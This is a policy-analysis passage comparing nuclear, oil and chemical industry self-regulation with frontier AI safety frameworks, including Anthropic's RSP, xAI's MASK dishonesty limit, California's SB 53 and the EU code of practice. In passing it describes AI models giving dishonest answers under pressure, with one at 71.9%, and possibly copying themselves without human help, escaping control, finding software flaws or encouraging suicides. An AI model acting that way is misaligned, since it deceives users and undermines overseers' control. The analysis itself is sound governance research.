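From December 1984, for example, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff who slept on the job. INPO wasn't satisfied with the response of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, so it scheduled more inspections and sent more letters. In the commission's account, INPO's concerns led the NRC to order the plant to close. Philadelphia Electric submitted a restart plan, which a panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned as seriously flawed. Several top executives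 lost their jobs in 1988.

INPO's inspectors found the problem, and its industry panel helped force out the managers responsible. But this took at least three years, and INPO's private pressure didn't work until the NRC had shut the plant. The episode is better evidence that an association can be effective when a regulator backs it than that it can be effective alone.

That arrangement is now under strain. Camacho reports that the NRC plans to reduce its inspections, and that its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies many of the agency's changes by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh also calls INPO's inspections "way more intrusive" than anything the NRC does. This reasoning is risky if members take INPO seriously partly because the NRC might act. INPO is also voluntary. All the utilities with nuclear plants belong to it, but only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for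 new reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Many of these companies are years from generating electricity, so they may still join, and an insurer could require them to.

### INPO's safety record and Davis-Besse

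US nuclear plants have become much safer since the 1980s, and the Oil Spill Commission gives INPO part of the credit. By about 2010, according to the Commission, "collective radiation accident rates" had fallen to a sixth of their 1980s level, and automatic emergency shutdowns had become much rarer. Camacho reports that MIT researchers modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and concluded that INPO had reduced unexpected shutdowns and increased time at full power.

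It is difficult to say how much of this improvement INPO caused, because the whole industry joined, leaving no similar US plants outside INPO for comparison. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, describes this as a general problem in concentrated industries, where nearly all companies tend to adopt a programme at the same time. Over the same years, operators also gained experience and had their own financial reasons to avoid shutdowns. The improvement is what one would expect if INPO worked, but some of it would probably have happened anyway.

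INPO also missed a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining held in the high-pressure cooling water. The corrosion had continued for years, and neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had found it. INPO's inspections are supposed to find management problems such as staff who tolerate a leak for years, even if inspectors who concentrate on people and procedures might not see damage to a particular piece of metal.

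The Davis-Besse case supports an older complaint by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that INPO and the NRC have not always inspected plants sceptically enough. The group has also asked whether INPO can be impartial when the companies it inspects fund it.

### The American Petroleum Institute as lobbyist and standard writer

The Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers and released more than four million barrels of oil. The Oil Spill Commission traced the blowout to mistakes by BP, which operated the well; Transocean, which owned the rig; and Halliburton, which supplied the cement meant to seal the well.

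Before the accident, the API wrote many of the industry's safety standards, and the US Department of the Interior often turned them into binding regulations. The API was also the industry's main lobbyist and regularly opposed new safety rules that would raise costs. The commission concluded that this made it an unreliable author of safety standards. An industry representative told the commission that the API's safety proposals had increasingly become the "lowest common denominator", meaning rules that almost every operator could already meet.

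The API's standards and the government's rules converged because the government copied the API, so any weakness in an API standard became a weakness in the law. Federal rules had no meaningful requirements for testing a well's cement and didn't cover the negative-pressure test, which checks that a well stays sealed when the pressure inside it drops.

It is less certain that stricter rules would have prevented the accident. Halliburton's cement had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests, and its managers apparently let the work go ahead without confirming a good result. A rule would therefore have helped only if it had required the job to stop after a failed test and someone had checked that it did.

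The commission's strongest evidence on lobbying concerns safety management systems, which require a company to identify its hazards and plan how to control them. The API published a recommended practice for these systems in 1993. But when the government tried to make them compulsory in the following decade, the API fought the proposal for years, even though many of the companies already used similar systems in the North Sea and Canada. Its opposition helped delay the requirement until after Deepwater Horizon.

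In *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011), the API's Erik Milito replied that the commission was "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident". The commission also used evidence from beyond Deepwater Horizon, which weakens this objection. It listed 79 accidents between 1996 and 2009 in which companies lost control of wells in the US part of the Gulf. It also found that from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times higher in US waters than in European waters, though many of the same companies worked in both. Differences in the work or in reporting could explain some of this gap, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

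The commission recommended a new safety institute modeled on INPO, with its own inspectors and separate from the API. Companies might have to report their audit scores to their boards and insurers. The government could make membership a condition of drilling, since it owns the oil under federal waters. Oil companies had some reasonable doubts. They use more varied technology than nuclear plants do, and inspectors on loan from a competitor might learn trade secrets. They also feared that cooperating on safety could expose them to antitrust claims.

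Safety and Health Magazine's *Blame to go around* reported that the API was already developing its own deepwater safety programme. In 2011 the API set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation, despite the commission's advice. The centre shares safety lessons and accredits the firms that audit companies' safety management systems. It can't stop a company from drilling; the federal government keeps that power.

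### Responsible Care and its members' pollution

Responsible Care began in Canada in 1985. In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, required all its members to adopt it. The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes" but no particular amount. King and Lenox note that a company could comply with it by using less paper in its offices.

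Each year, companies assessed their own progress and sent the association the result, signed by their chief executive. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never expelled one for failing to meet the programme's requirements.

King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public database in which US factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals, to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

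King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because simply adding up pounds of emissions would treat food colouring and arsenic alike. They divided the emissions of each chemical by the smallest accidental spill that a company must report to the authorities, which is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they then estimated what a facility of a given size would normally emit, and measured how far each facility was above or below this.

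Companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to be members. King and Lenox compared how fast firms improved, allowing for differences such as size and past pollution, and found that members improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and the rate of improvement rose after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme began.

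These results don't prove that Responsible Care slowed its members' progress, since companies chose whether to join, and some might have joined because they found pollution hard to reduce and wanted help. King and Lenox therefore ran another test that controlled for lasting differences between firms, and the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. But this test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. It is safer to conclude that the programme produced no visible improvement than that it did harm.

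Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed self-selection using data on 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that would make a company more likely to join the programme but wouldn't affect pollution at the plant in question. For example, if Dow's plant in New Jersey faced local pressure to clean up, Dow might be more likely to join, but that pressure shouldn't directly change pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. They could then estimate the programme's effect using only the variation in membership that these outside factors explained.

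On average, they found no reduction in pollution per employee, their rough substitute for pollution relative to output. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rose by 7–9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In their final estimates in 2013, from a larger sample of 3,278 plants, Responsible Care membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, enough to cancel about three and a half years of the average 4% annual decline.

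The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up the company's other plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested this statistically, but the assumption is debatable for a large chemical company, because engineers at different plants presumably talk to one another. Before statistical adjustment, members' air pollution per employee in their earlier sample also fell faster than non-members', by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000 compared with 2.6%. The estimated harm therefore depends heavily on the adjustments, and its size changed a good deal between versions. Both studies support the more modest conclusion that there is no good evidence that the programme reduced its members' pollution.

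The association then changed the rules. A defender of the programme said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that the programme had added a security programme with compulsory outside verification. The trade magazine Chemical Processing later praised the programme's compulsory auditing. Outside certification fixed an obvious weakness, but it is unclear how much it reduced pollution from members' plants, because neither account measures this and both studies end before the changes could have had much influence.

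### Why INPO had more power over its members

Companies in all three industries suffered from one another's accidents, so shared reputation can't explain why INPO seems to have achieved more. Shared reputation may still have mattered more in nuclear power, where a serious accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. Ordinary chemical pollution is less visible, and King and Lenox point out that a chemical association can protect its members' reputation by changing what people think about pollution, without reducing it.

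INPO also had visiting inspectors and outside penalties, while Responsible Care relied on self-assessment and an unused threat of expulsion. Either difference could explain much of the result. The inspectors got some of their influence from the insurer and the NRC, and gave the NRC information it would otherwise have lacked. In addition, INPO had only 26 member companies in 2010, and Rees thought that government regulation had reduced competition between them, so they had less reason to undercut one another on safety.

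King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can inspect members and penalise them. These could be a regulator, an independent certifier or even the press. An insurer might also do this. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that if one AI company caused an "AI Three Mile Island", it would damage the others' reputations. He proposes a specialised insurer, preferably one that the companies own jointly, to cover catastrophic risks. He thinks this would need a government mandate because companies are unlikely to set up such an insurer by themselves. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he may have a commercial interest in the proposal. An AI insurer would at first have much less information for setting prices than the nuclear insurer, which could rely on decades of operating data and INPO's inspections of 66 sites.

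### The case for and against confidential inspections

INPO keeps its grades private so that people will be candid. A plant manager is more likely to admit a mistake to visiting engineers if it won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. INPO also shares the lessons from a failure with every other plant, without naming the site. Oil companies' worries about trade secrets and antitrust claims suggest that some wouldn't cooperate at all without such protection.

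But INPO doesn't publish its assessments, so people who live near a plant, investors and researchers can't see its grade or check whether grades predict later trouble. They have to trust INPO to tell the NRC when a problem is serious enough. King and Lenox warn that membership of a secretive programme can act as a "smoke screen" that makes careless companies look careful.

An association could keep what staff tell inspectors confidential while its members published accidents, emergency shutdowns and other outcomes in a common format. That would protect much of the candour that INPO values and still let outsiders check whether the programme was working. Chemical companies assessed themselves privately under Responsible Care, but King and Lenox could still test the programme because a separate law made factories publish their emissions. Publishing outcomes would help less with rare disasters,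 because a plant like Davis-Besse can have good figures for years while its reactor lid corrodes.

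## Frontier AI: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the company frameworks after it

Frontier AI developers started writing safety rules one company at a time, before any accident had forced them to. In September 2023 Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework from an AI developer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. Anthropic counts as a leading company here only because it was first. Its rivals could ignore the RSP without losing access to anything they needed, whereas Netscape spread SSL through a popular browser and Google could shut a certificate authority out of Chrome.

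The RSP is a company standard, although Anthropic had outside help with it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic (2023) thanks it, under its former name ARC Evals, for substantial advice. But nobody from METR had a vote, and Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

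### From test result to pause

The first version of the RSP dealt only with catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that wouldn't have happened without it. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely copied from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It put its own model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it could do either of two things, after extra tuning that cost less than 1% of its training:

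- substantially increase the risk that someone deliberately causes a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks
- show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, which meant succeeding at half of a set list of tasks

Each level required its own safeguards. For ASL-3, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. It could release the model only after world-class experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

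The procedure worked as follows:

1. Anthropic tests the model every three months, and each time its "effective compute" grows fourfold. Effective compute measures how much computing power went into training and counts better training methods as extra power.
2. If the model stays below the warning level, training continues.
3. If it reaches the warning level and the security for the next ASL is ready, Anthropic switches that security on and continues.
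4. If the security isn't ready, Anthropic pauses training and checks whether the test was too cautious. If it was, Anthropic writes a new test, updates the policy and continues. If it wasn't, training stays paused until the security is in place.
5. If the model has already passed the danger level, Anthropic locks down the weights, and its leaders decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose a model would set off the warning at 1 unit of effective compute and become dangerous at 6. If Anthropic tests it just before 1 unit, the model passes, and the next test comes after a fourfold increase, just before 4 units. Even in this worst case, effective compute could grow by half after the second test before the model became dangerous.

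That calculation is only as good as the estimate of how ability grows with computing power. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. Anthropic also lengthened the three-month testing interval to six months, because frequent testing had left its staff too little time to test thoroughly, and replaced the fixed tests with a broader argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. These reasons are sensible, but each change made it harder for an outsider to tell whether Anthropic had broken its own rule.

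### How the idea spread

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic's announcement *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

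The promise was voluntary, and whether a company had kept it was sometimes open to interpretation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Seoul commitments, which included being transparent about a model's risk assessments. But Fortune (2025) reported that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests.

METR compared the twelve frameworks and recorded which elements each one included:

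| Element | Number of frameworks | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Some form of oversight | 12 | None |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Protection of the weights against theft | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| A timetable for testing | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for stopping a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
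| Conditions for stopping development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

All twelve companies make the easy promises of some oversight and a way to update the document, but fewer accept conditions that could stop a product. The counts also make the frameworks look slightly stronger than they are, because METR recorded whether an element was present, not how strict it was.

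### Similar thresholds with different wording

Most of the frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and many cover AI that automates AI research. Even on biological weapons, though, the companies set their thresholds at different points. These are the versions METR compared:

| Company and level | Whom the model helps | What they can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and use it |
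| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Microsoft, High | People with medium skills, or experts | Develop and deliver a known threat (medium skills) or a new one (experts) |
| Magic | Non-experts, or experts | Synthesise a pandemic agent (non-experts) or a new biological threat (experts) |

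The companies also measure the help against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world that has no generative AI. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a model gives a biology student dangerous help that two rival models already offer, the rivals don't affect the assessment under OpenAI's baseline, but under Meta's wording the company could argue that its model adds nothing unique.

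The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ between companies. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model rated High and during development for one rated Critical. Amazon and xAI set conditions for stopping a release but none for stopping development. The companies' standards therefore converged on what a developer should consider, but each developer chooses its own values, much as with Mobileye's rule and the IEEE standard.

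### The end of the unconditional pause

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of the RSP. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which drops that promise. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own commitments include keeping its existing ASL-3 safeguards. Tougher measures, such as security that would stop a foreign state from stealing the model weights, are now recommendations for the industry.

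The current version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, retains three commitments that depend on its competitors. It defines a "highly capable" model as one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that coincides with a doubling in the pace of AI progress that AI itself plausibly caused.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
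| Every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that its risks are contained | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out the case Anthropic worries about most, a close race against a careless competitor. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing. Its firm promises to delay therefore cover the situations where delay would put it at the least disadvantage. Anthropic also concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

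Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses and the others don't, those with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also gives three practical reasons:

- The thresholds turned out to be vague. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't easily argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that it is high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models come out before such trials finish.
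- Governments have acted slowly, and US politics has turned towards competitiveness.
- A single company may be unable to put some safeguards in place. A report by the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, gave another reason for the change. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But almost anyone who tests their own work will face the same pressure if a rule penalizes them for finding a danger in it.

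Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but later accepted it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use an escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third because the second would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its models added little risk. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused.

The pause had been conditional for some time. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. In October 2024, according to Williams and Freund, it widened the exception to cover cases where any developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in his own name, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but admits that people could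 easily think it had bound itself.

They got that impression from Anthropic. Even after the escape clause grew, the executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The 2023 version went further, saying that Anthropic would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. To avoid a "race to the bottom", a footnote ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. Competition was not a new problem in 2026. Two outside researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

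Honesty is still a good argument for the change, since a promise the company expects to break could mislead people more than no promise at all. But it is a weaker defense of having advertised the promise for more than two years. The episode also fits the prediction that companies won't keep a burdensome safety rule unless they face consequences for breaking it. Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 safeguards, which it says came at a reasonable cost, but dropped its promise to pause. Pausing might have made it lose its place at the frontier.

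In return, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as non-binding, and a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover its most significant internal models as well as its public ones. A report needs outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version, or if the trust asks for a review. Anthropic discloses more than it did before, but it still decides most of what outsiders see.

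### Grades from outside

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Some of them cited their competitors' behaviour. With these changes, the companies' frameworks were again converging, but on a weaker rule than before.

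For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades on the US scale, from 0 points for an F to 4 for an A.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety frameworks |
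|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The reviewers most harshly criticized the companies' plans for controlling much more powerful AI, and graded none above D+. They also complained that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who could stop a release.

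The grades are informed opinions rather than measurements. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of As and Fs. Companies also earn credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a public statement on superintelligence, which reflect willingness to cooperate with campaigners as much as safety. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D− for safety frameworks although neither has published one, largely because the reviewers took account of Chinese regulation. The ranking at the top also depends heavily on how much a company publishes. The low marks are more informative, because even a panel that rewards openness gave no company an overall grade as high as a B.

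### xAI's limit on dishonest answers

xAI did what the reviewers wanted and set a numerical limit. In February 2025 it published xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), which covered only future models that it had not begun to develop, and promised an updated version within three months. xAI (2025) dated the finished framework 20 August, so it was about three months late.

xAI's limit used MASK, a test that pressures a model to lie and checks whether its answer contradicts what it otherwise indicates is true. xAI would release a model only if it was dishonest less than "1 out of 2" times, according to a passage quoted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post also objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic loss of control that the limit was meant to prevent.

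About a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers. Gallagher, writing about the work of the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' promises, reports that the model gave dishonest answers 71.9% of the time, nearly 22 percentage points above the limit. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

xAI's own description of the model makes this hard to accept. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that people can use it as a general-purpose chat model. For that reason, xAI ran the same safety tests on it as on Grok 4, leaving out only those for political bias, persuasion and sycophancy. It then rated the overall risk of misuse and loss of control as low. If the model was general enough to need the tests, it was presumably general enough for the limit. A coding model may also deserve a stricter limit,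 because programmers let such models act on their behalf and may not check every step.

Later results show that whether a model passes can depend on the details of the test. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page, gives that model a dishonesty rate of 47% when it reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't, so it meets the 50% limit only when it reasons. Gallagher reports 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate but apparently means dishonesty.) With 1,000 questions, chance alone could move such a result by about three points either way, so a score of 49% doesn't establish that the true rate is below 50%.

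A limit that allows a model to lie almost half the time is very weak, but because it was precise, anyone with the framework and a test score could see that 71.9 exceeded the limit of 50. If xAI had promised only that its models would be "sufficiently honest", nobody could have shown that it broke the promise.

### What the frameworks brought to light

The frameworks led companies to look for some dangers and publish what they found. METR's comparison quotes OpenAI's finding that its deep research system, before safeguards, was close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, though it wasn't sure its models had passed the threshold that required them. To meet the standard, it developed classifiers, separate programs that check questions and answers and block dangerous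 ones. Some other companies then introduced similar classifiers. Anthropic says the RSP pushed it to do this work, which is plausible, though it might have built some of the same defences anyway.

Cyberattacks are a less favorable example. Anthropic had listed them as an ability it was actively assessing, but Williams and Freund found that it removed the references to them in version 3.0 of the RSP. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown software flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser in the first half of 2026, and could write working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to release without restrictions. Version 3.4 of the RSP, from July, still has no threshold for cyberattacks, so Anthropic seems to have made that decision without relying on the RSP's thresholds. OpenAI had kept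 cybersecurity as a category in its framework and rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model High in February 2026. One company's framework can cover a risk that another's leaves out, but nothing obliges the second company to add it.

The frameworks also leave out harm that is serious but not catastrophic. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged. Anthropic originally set the threshold for a catastrophe at around thousands of deaths, so a case like this could never have triggered an RSP safeguard, however often it happened to separate users. Anthropic said from the start that it handled other harms outside the RSP. Cohere's framework is an exception among the twelve because it covers child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

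Outsiders found other problems by comparing published documents, much as Ayer had found suspicious certificates in public logs. Gallagher describes two from February 2026:

- OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against misaligned behaviour, meaning a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, once GPT-5.3-Codex reached High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear.
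- Google had promised new tests after a "material increase in performance". It then released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. At first Google said that the tests of the older model still applied, and later that it had run more. A week after the release, it published a safety document for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Gallagher suspects Deep Think had been using all along.

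In both cases, the company decided what its own rule meant, and nobody outside had the authority to overrule it before release. Neither case proves that a model was dangerous. This method also finds only the failures that show up in published documents, so if a company runs a poor test but describes it well, an outsider without access to the model will probably never know.

### California makes publication a duty

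California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. Developers choose these thresholds themselves. New York's RAISE Act also requires companies to publish frameworks and follow them.

The law affected what companies wrote. On 31 December 2025 xAI (2025) issued a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, whose title nearly matches the term in the law. The framework referred to outside standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI systems and practices from the Frontier Model Forum. In the June 2026 edition, xAI (2026) took its categories of risk from the EU's code of practice. The company's vocabulary had moved towards the wider standards in less than a year, but its practice may not have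 moved as far, because the Future of Life Institute, which stopped collecting evidence a few weeks before the June edition, found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release.

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework but not for writing a weak one, so a cautious lawyer would advise putting as few firm promises as possible into the legal document. Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the RSP, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic says it wants to keep the RSP focused on its most important measures rather than expand it to cover every legal obligation. That may well be true, but the separation also means the law doesn't enforce the RSP's more detailed promises.

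The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53 is right not to prescribe what company frameworks contain, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to set good technical standards. Anthropic's sixfold margin, which lasted only 13 months, supports him. But this is a reason to keep technical details out of a statute, and it doesn't justify letting companies check themselves. California could have left the thresholds to developers and still required an outside evaluator to test whether a model had crossed them.

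The maximum penalty is also small, at $1 million per violation. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year, roughly what Gallagher reported for Anthropic in early 2026, takes in that much in less than half an hour. The bad publicity from a proven violation would probably cost it more than the fine.

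## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

Unlike California's law, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out what a developer's safety framework has to cover, and people outside the industry wrote it.

The AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and form the basis of many products. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties because these models pose "systemic risk", meaning harm from frontier capabilities that could spread widely through those products. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The code explains how to meet these duties in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission (2025) describes the third chapter as dealing with risks from the most advanced models.

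Developers can ignore the code and show in some other way that they comply with the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) states that those who follow the code gain a presumption of conformity. The official text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), is worded more cautiously, stating that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

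### How outsiders wrote the code

Lawmakers added general-purpose AI to the Act late in the negotiations, and formal standards would have taken too long, so they chose a code of practice. The Commission appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. Those responsible for the safety chapter included Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote several drafts over nine months, with comments from more than a thousand participants from industry, universities and civil society. The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025.

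The process was multi-stakeholder in an unusual sense, because most outsiders could only comment but some led the drafting. This gave outsiders more influence over the text than consumer groups or trade unions have in JTC 21. The companies had influence too, because signing was voluntary and the chairs needed a text that the main developers would accept.

The Act gives model providers the leading role in drawing up a code and other participants a supporting role, and the providers had their own workshops with the chairs. In June 2025 Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati argued that several large US companies had used privileged access to weaken the text. Gardhouse and two colleagues repeat the complaint, but one of them is Oueslati, so this isn't independent confirmation. The companies did have this access, partly because of the law, but its effect on the text is harder to establish.

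The drafts offer some clues. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, had 16 commitments on systemic risk, and the final chapter has 10. That alone proves little, because the chairs could have merged commitments without weakening them. Two other changes are more informative:

- The third draft dropped key performance indicators, or measurable signs of whether a company was complying, and strengthened the reporting duties instead. An indicator might have been, for example, the share of outside testers' findings that a company fixes within a month. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, gained fuller reports, but everyone else lost a simple way to compare companies.
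- The third draft included recommendations to the AI Office on reviewing the code. When the final version appeared, the chairs were still asking the Commission for a regular review, perhaps every two years. Their statement accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

It is unclear from the changes themselves who asked for them. Companies had an obvious reason to dislike indicators, but the chairs might also have doubted that anyone could choose good ones for such a new technology.

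### What the safety chapter requires

A signatory has to assess at least four risks for every model the chapter covers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, such as using a model to distort the beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers

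It must also write a framework, give the AI Office an unredacted copy, and go through these steps before it puts a model on the market:

1. Look for further systemic risks beyond the four.
2. Analyse each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could occur, and estimating its probability and severity.
3. Compare the result with the company's own risk tiers, allowing a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that fail.
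4. If the risk is unacceptable, add safeguards and start again.

The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Anthropic introduced this design in 2023. The table compares the code's main duties with the twelve company frameworks that METR examined and the five that *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared with risk-management standards. METR counted in December 2025, five months after the code appeared, so its figures may overstate what companies did before the code.

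| Duty | In company frameworks | What the code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | 9 of 12 had capability thresholds | A written justification and a safety margin |
| Stopping at unacceptable risk | 9 of 12 had conditions for stopping a release, 8 for stopping development | One rule for all signatories, which also covers withdrawing a released model |
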